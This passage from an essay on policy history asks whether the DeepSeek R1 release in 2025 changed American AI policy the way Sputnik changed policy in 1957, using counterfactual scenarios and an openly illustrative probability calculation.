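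Two of his cases show why the difference between a deadlock and a trend matters. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, more than a year before a commission began to investigate them. Many of the act's provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. Birkland also cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that American civilian nuclear power was "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974, five years before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant that many people blame for the industry's collapse.

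In both cases the change had begun, or people had wanted it, before the event. But it is hard to imagine Congress passing the Patriot Act in 2001 without the attacks, whereas the nuclear industry would have declined even without the accident. So to judge whether an event caused a policy, we have to ask whether anything was blocking the policy before the event, as well as whether the policy was older than the event.

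### What Sputnik changed

The Irish Times' *Will the US respond to AI rivals in the same way* gives the familiar account of the American response to Sputnik. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite on 4 October 1957, and shocked Americans responded within a year. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put more than $1 billion into science, mathematics and languages. Eisenhower set up NASA to run civilian space programmes, and the Pentagon created an agency for high-risk research.

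Historians have questioned how widespread the Sputnik shock was. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, Robert Divine judged in *The Sputnik Challenge* that Eisenhower was right to refuse "hasty or extreme measures" but failed to persuade Americans that all was well. Yanek Mieczkowski later argued that most Americans had not panicked. He thought "elite voices", mainly politicians and journalists, had created the crisis, and that the defence industry and scientists had joined in because they saw a chance to get government money. His view is supported by a survey at the time, in which about 95% of Americans knew about Sputnik but 40% had dismissed it without serious thought.

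The idea behind the education act predated Sputnik. In 1953 Eisenhower set up a committee on the shortage of scientists and engineers, according to *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* (Johanningmeier, 2012). In November 1956 *Parents' Magazine* ran an article on "The Coming International Brains Race", which is reproduced in Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis*. That same season *U.S. News & World Report* interviewed Arthur Bestor, a historian who thought American schools had abandoned serious learning. After Sputnik, the magazine interviewed him again about what had gone wrong, according to Education Week (2007). Marion Folsom, the cabinet secretary responsible for education, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned towards mathematics and science before the launch because Congress was unlikely to pay for classrooms.

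But Congress had been stuck for years on whether to give schools federal money. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, explained why in the Senate Historical Office interview *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). The Senate had passed many school aid bills, and all of them had died in the House. McClure blamed the Chamber of Commerce, which he said fought the bills with "Reds, race, and religion". Its allies warned of socialism, southern members feared that federal money would bring desegregation, and others objected to helping Catholic schools.

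After the launch, McClure wrote a memo telling his chairman, Lister Hill, that this was the opportunity they had been waiting for. The staff collected proposals from scientific societies and foreign-language teachers, and had a bill by January. McClure also claimed to have invented its title, which he thought had nothing to do with the purpose of education. "It was a horrible title, but it worked," he said. Davis (2011), in *The NDEA and American Education*, recalls Senator Ralph Yarborough saying that the title was his own idea, chosen because nobody would oppose national defence.

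Barbara Clowse followed the bargaining over the bill in *Brainpower for the Cold War* (1981), and Wayne Urban returned to it in *More than Science and Sputnik* (2010), the book that Davis was reviewing. Sputnik helped some old proposals and not others. The main teachers' organisation had backed a rival bill to raise teachers' pay and build schools, but that bill never reached the floor of either house. The House replaced the administration's plan for 10,000 scholarships a year with loans. Urban found that the act did little for school science and much more for universities.

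So the act probably would not have passed in 1958 without Sputnik, even though few of its ideas were new. Folsom's plan would more likely have failed in the House, as the earlier bills had, because the fight over desegregating schools in Little Rock had just made the subject more bitter. It might still have passed, since it was cheaper and narrower than those bills.

NASA was a newer idea. Eisenhower first spoke publicly about a civilian space agency on 13 November 1957, according to NASA's history. In February 1958 he still told Republican leaders that he preferred to leave space to the Defense Department, but his science advisers changed his mind over the following month. Some senators wanted to give the work to the Atomic Energy Commission, and others wanted a new Department of Science and Technology. Even so, 8,000 of NASA's first 8,240 staff came from an aeronautics research body that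 had existed since 1915. The United States had also planned to launch a satellite in 1958 whatever the Soviets did. Without Sputnik, it would still have launched satellites but probably would not have created NASA in 1958.

### Where the comparison with DeepSeek holds

After Sputnik in 1957 and DeepSeek in 2025, politicians, journalists and businesses with something to gain were more alarmed than the general public, and they used each event to promote proposals they already had. Birkland expects an event to produce a burst of such proposals, few of which survive. In early 2025, Chuck Schumer's call for public investment and Josh Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China both failed, while deregulation, which was already government policy, continued.

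Education bills had died in the House for years before Sputnik, but nothing was blocking the repeal of Biden's AI order in January 2025, so the comparison with Sputnik is weaker here. Trump had just won an election after promising the repeal, and he could do it with a signature. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal and the politics were already in place before R1. For domestic AI rules, DeepSeek therefore looks more like Three Mile Island than Sputnik. DeepSeek also didn't break the deadlock over state AI laws, as the Senate removed the proposed ban on them from the budget bill despite months of argument about China.

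Most critics of the Sputnik comparison focus on the technology. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, found "few meaningful parallels". DeepSeek had trained its models on American chips that it obtained before export controls covered them. Western companies already knew many of its techniques and could copy the rest from its published work. In RUSI's view, a true Sputnik moment would require China to overtake the United States, perhaps through a different approach to AI or by using AI more widely across its economy. Even Rampell, who made the comparison at length, called it "a bit imprecise".

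These objections are right about the technology, but they do less to weaken the political comparison. Sputnik didn't prove what American politicians said it did either, and a misleading event can still change policy. Eisenhower knew from spy planes that the Soviets were at most a few months ahead in developing long-range missiles, but he couldn't say so without revealing the flights.

The phrase "Sputnik moment" had also become rather overused. The Deseret News column *Real leadership takes time and vision* (2025) complained that Americans had declared two in one week, one over DeepSeek and the other over poor school test results.

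The largest difference between Sputnik and DeepSeek is in what followed. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* points out that the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, tripled in the year after Sputnik. In 2025 Trump proposed cutting it by 56%. The post calls the response to DeepSeek "anxiety and retreat". That blames DeepSeek too much, since the administration had its own reasons for cutting science and attacking universities, and the post accepts that some of the trends were older. But the post is right that DeepSeek led to no new institution like NASA and no law like the education act. Companies didn't change course much either. *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025) notes that Microsoft and Meta kept their spending plans.

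### Building the counterfactual

A good counterfactual for early 2025 changes as little as possible. If China had no AI industry, there would have been no chip controls to argue about, and we couldn't isolate DeepSeek's effect. It is enough to suppose that R1 still comes out on 20 January, but its app never reaches the top of the App Store and Nvidia's shares don't collapse. That is easy to believe, because DeepSeek's two previous models went almost unnoticed outside the industry. Malik imagined the same model coming from an American university, which is a good way to test the separate question of how much its Chinese origin mattered.

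A scenario without DeepSeek has to keep everything that was already under way. Trump has still made his promises, OpenAI still wants data centres and lighter rules, and Ted Cruz still chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Each outcome also has to be judged separately, because the same event can be necessary for one and not another. Sputnik, for example, could have been necessary for the creation of NASA in 1958 but not for the launch of an American satellite.

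The table applies these rules to three scenarios. "Unchanged" means the outcome would have happened at about the same time and in much the same form, and "absent" means it would not have happened in 2025.

| Outcome | R1 stays a specialists' story | R1 appears, but Harris is president | Another Chinese model replaces R1 within months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order | Unchanged | Absent | Unchanged |
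| Stargate | Unchanged | Weaker or later | Unchanged |
| Order of 23 January | Unchanged | Absent | Unchanged |
| Vance's Paris speech | Unchanged | Absent | Unchanged |
| AI Action Plan | Weaker in a few proposals | Absent | Weaker in a few proposals |
| Argument for tighter export controls | Weaker or later | Unchanged | Weaker or later |
| "Sputnik" language | Absent | Unchanged | Weaker or later |
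| May 2025 Senate hearing | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| US open-weight releases | Weaker or later | Unchanged | Weaker or later |

### If R1 had stayed a specialists' story

The January decisions are the easiest to judge, because Trump and Stargate's backers made them before the DeepSeek shock. Vance's speech came after the shock but repeated the main points of the January order, so he would probably have given much the same speech without DeepSeek.

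The AI Action Plan would have appeared in July, because Trump's January order set the deadline. It would probably still have been about winning the AI race, since David Sacks was already talking about dominating AI when Trump signed the order. But officials would have had less reason to propose testing Chinese models for censorship, and would have pressed less urgently for American open models.

The effect on export controls is the hardest to judge. According to Goodrich, lawmakers from both parties called for limits on Nvidia's H20 chip after R1. The H20 was the best chip Nvidia could sell to China without a licence, and it was particularly good at running a finished model for users, which DeepSeek needed to do on a large scale. Without the shock, fewer people in Congress would have had a reason to learn this. The government might still have restricted the H20 in April, when Trump was raising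 tariffs on China and looking for ways to pressure Beijing. A delay of some months seems more likely than no restriction, but there is little evidence for either.

Without DeepSeek, early 2025 would most clearly have lacked the "Sputnik" comparison. People had used it for AI before, but they needed an event to attach it to, and no other event that winter fit nearly as well. Race talk in general would have continued, because Stargate and the new government's statements gave journalists plenty of reasons to write about American dominance.

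DeepSeek gave senators and witnesses something to talk about at the Senate hearing on 8 May, but the hearing would have gone ahead without it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* gives its full title as "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". Cruz was a new Republican chairman with an interest in AI, and he had opposed Biden's AI rules long before R1. He would have held a hearing like this within his first few months. The timing also doesn't look like a reaction to an emergency. Lyndon Johnson, then leader of the Senate's Democrats, began planning an investigation on the night of Sputnik's launch, according to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*. He opened hearings 52 days later and called 73 witnesses. Cruz's hearing came 101 days after the DeepSeek shock.

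DeepSeek's effect on open-weight releases differed by company. Meta had been publishing open-weight models since 2023 and was already developing its next one. OpenAI reconsidered its open-weight strategy only after the DeepSeek shock. If R1 had been popular with programmers but caused no wider shock, OpenAI would have faced some of the same pressure, and might have released its open-weight models months later than August 2025. If R1 had never existed, the delay would probably have been longer, because OpenAI would have been losing fewer customers to a free rival.

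### If Kamala Harris had won

In this scenario, R1 and the market crash still happen, but Trump loses the 2024 election. A small shift in votes would have been enough, since he won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than two percentage points each, and Harris needed all three. Republicans would still have controlled the Senate, because most of the seats they gained were not that close.

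Harris had talked about both the risks of AI and the race with China. In November 2023 she spoke in London about the harms of AI, on the day the Bletchley Park summit opened. In August 2024 she told the Democratic convention that the United States would lead the world in AI and that America, not China, would win the competition for the century. As president, she would probably have responded to DeepSeek by promising to stay ahead, as Schumer did, while keeping Biden's safety order.

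If Harris had won, she would not have revoked Biden's order or issued the 23 January order, and Vance would have remained a senator. She might have published her own AI strategy, but it would not have told agencies to undo what Biden's order had put in place. It is less clear what would have happened to Stargate. SoftBank's chief executive told Trump that the partners would not have gone ahead if he had lost, but construction was already under way in Texas and OpenAI needed the computing power under any president. The companies would probably have started with a smaller pledge and no White House ceremony.

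Harris would have supported the chip controls more dependably than Trump did. Biden had tightened them in 2023 and again in December 2024, and Harris had no obvious reason to drop his final rule or to allow H20 sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. OpenAI released open models mostly for commercial reasons, which would have been the same.

R1 might well have caused more political trouble for Harris than it did for Trump. In 1957 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, immediately blamed Eisenhower's tight budgets for the Soviet success with Sputnik. Republicans in 2025 would have blamed Harris's safety rules for China's success with R1, and Cruz could have used his committee to make the case. A president defending AI rules would have been deadlocked with a Senate attacking them. Harris might have weakened some of the rules under pressure, much as Eisenhower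 agreed to spend more on defence than he thought necessary. DeepSeek would then have been a but-for cause of the changes, which it was not in reality because Trump had already got rid of the rules.

Still, the pressure probably would not have produced anything close to Trump's first week. With Harris in office, R1 would have led to plenty of race talk and a harder line on chips, but the federal government would still have required companies to report their safety tests.

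### If another Chinese model had replaced R1

Other Chinese companies were also close to OpenAI. Shortly before the Lunar New Year on 29 January, three Chinese laboratories besides DeepSeek announced models that they said could match or beat o1, according to CSIS. One of them, Moonshot AI, released a reasoning model on the same day as R1. CSIS thought the Chinese government had probably coordinated the releases, but it offered no evidence, and companies have an ordinary reason to finish work before a long national holiday. Goodrich described DeepSeek as an outlier with no strong connection to the government.

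These models got very little attention in the United States, perhaps because Americans would have ignored them anyway, or because DeepSeek was taking all the attention. The first explanation seems more likely for January, since Moonshot did not release its model's weights and none of the three had R1's combination of a free English-language app, downloadable weights and a famously low training cost. In early March, Alibaba released an open-weight reasoning model that it said performed about as well as R1. This model is the most likely replacement for R1, but Alibaba's engineers could read DeepSeek's paper by then and might have needed longer without R1.

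Suppose a Chinese model had alarmed Americans in April. The first month's decisions would already have been made. Public comments on the AI Action Plan closed on 15 March, so OpenAI could not have built its submission around the new rival. Officials, though, would have had three months to add proposals about Chinese models. Trump's tariffs were already causing share prices to fall sharply in early April, so a fall in Nvidia's shares would have been harder to blame on a Chinese company. People would probably have compared the model to Sputnik, but the comparison would have competed with a trade war for attention.

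The alarm over Kimi K3 in July 2026 is some evidence that another laboratory could have caused the same kind of alarm as DeepSeek. If so, DeepSeek itself was less necessary than Chinese progress in general. American officials would eventually have learned that Chinese companies were only months behind. DeepSeek determined when most of them learned it, and the app and the crash made the discovery unusually memorable.

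### How likely is it that DeepSeek was necessary?

Words such as "unchanged" hide a good deal of uncertainty, and a small calculation makes it easier to see. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the Senate had a 0.80 chance of holding a hearing on winning the AI race in May 2025 without DeepSeek, and a 0.95 chance with it. Statisticians call the chance that an outcome needed a particular cause, given that both occurred, the probability of necessity:

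*probability that DeepSeek was necessary = 1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.16*

Imagine 100 versions of early 2025. The Senate holds the hearing in 80 of them without DeepSeek and in 95 with it, so in 15 versions the hearing happens only because of DeepSeek. The hearing did take place, so we are in one of the 95. That gives about a 16% chance (15 out of 95) that it happened only because of DeepSeek, and an 84% chance that senators would have held it anyway.

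The calculation assumes that DeepSeek never made the hearing less likely, which could be wrong. For example, the committee might have dropped its general hearing in favour of an emergency one about Chinese apps. If that happened in all five of the versions where DeepSeek appears and there is no hearing, DeepSeek would have prevented five hearings and caused 20. The probability that it was necessary would then be 20 out of 95, or about 0.21, the highest possible with these two starting numbers.

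It also assumes that nothing else explains the difference between 0.80 and 0.95. If someone estimated the lower number from years when Democrats ran the committee and the higher one from 2025, when Cruz did, part of the gap would be due to Cruz. If a committee under Cruz had a 0.93 chance of holding the hearing without DeepSeek, the probability that DeepSeek was necessary would fall to about 0.02.

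The result applies only to whether the hearing took place. DeepSeek may have mattered more to its title, its witnesses or the number of times senators mentioned China. Altman's remark that government approval for new models would be "disastrous" needs a separate estimate, which should also be low because he had moved away from licensing before R1 came out.
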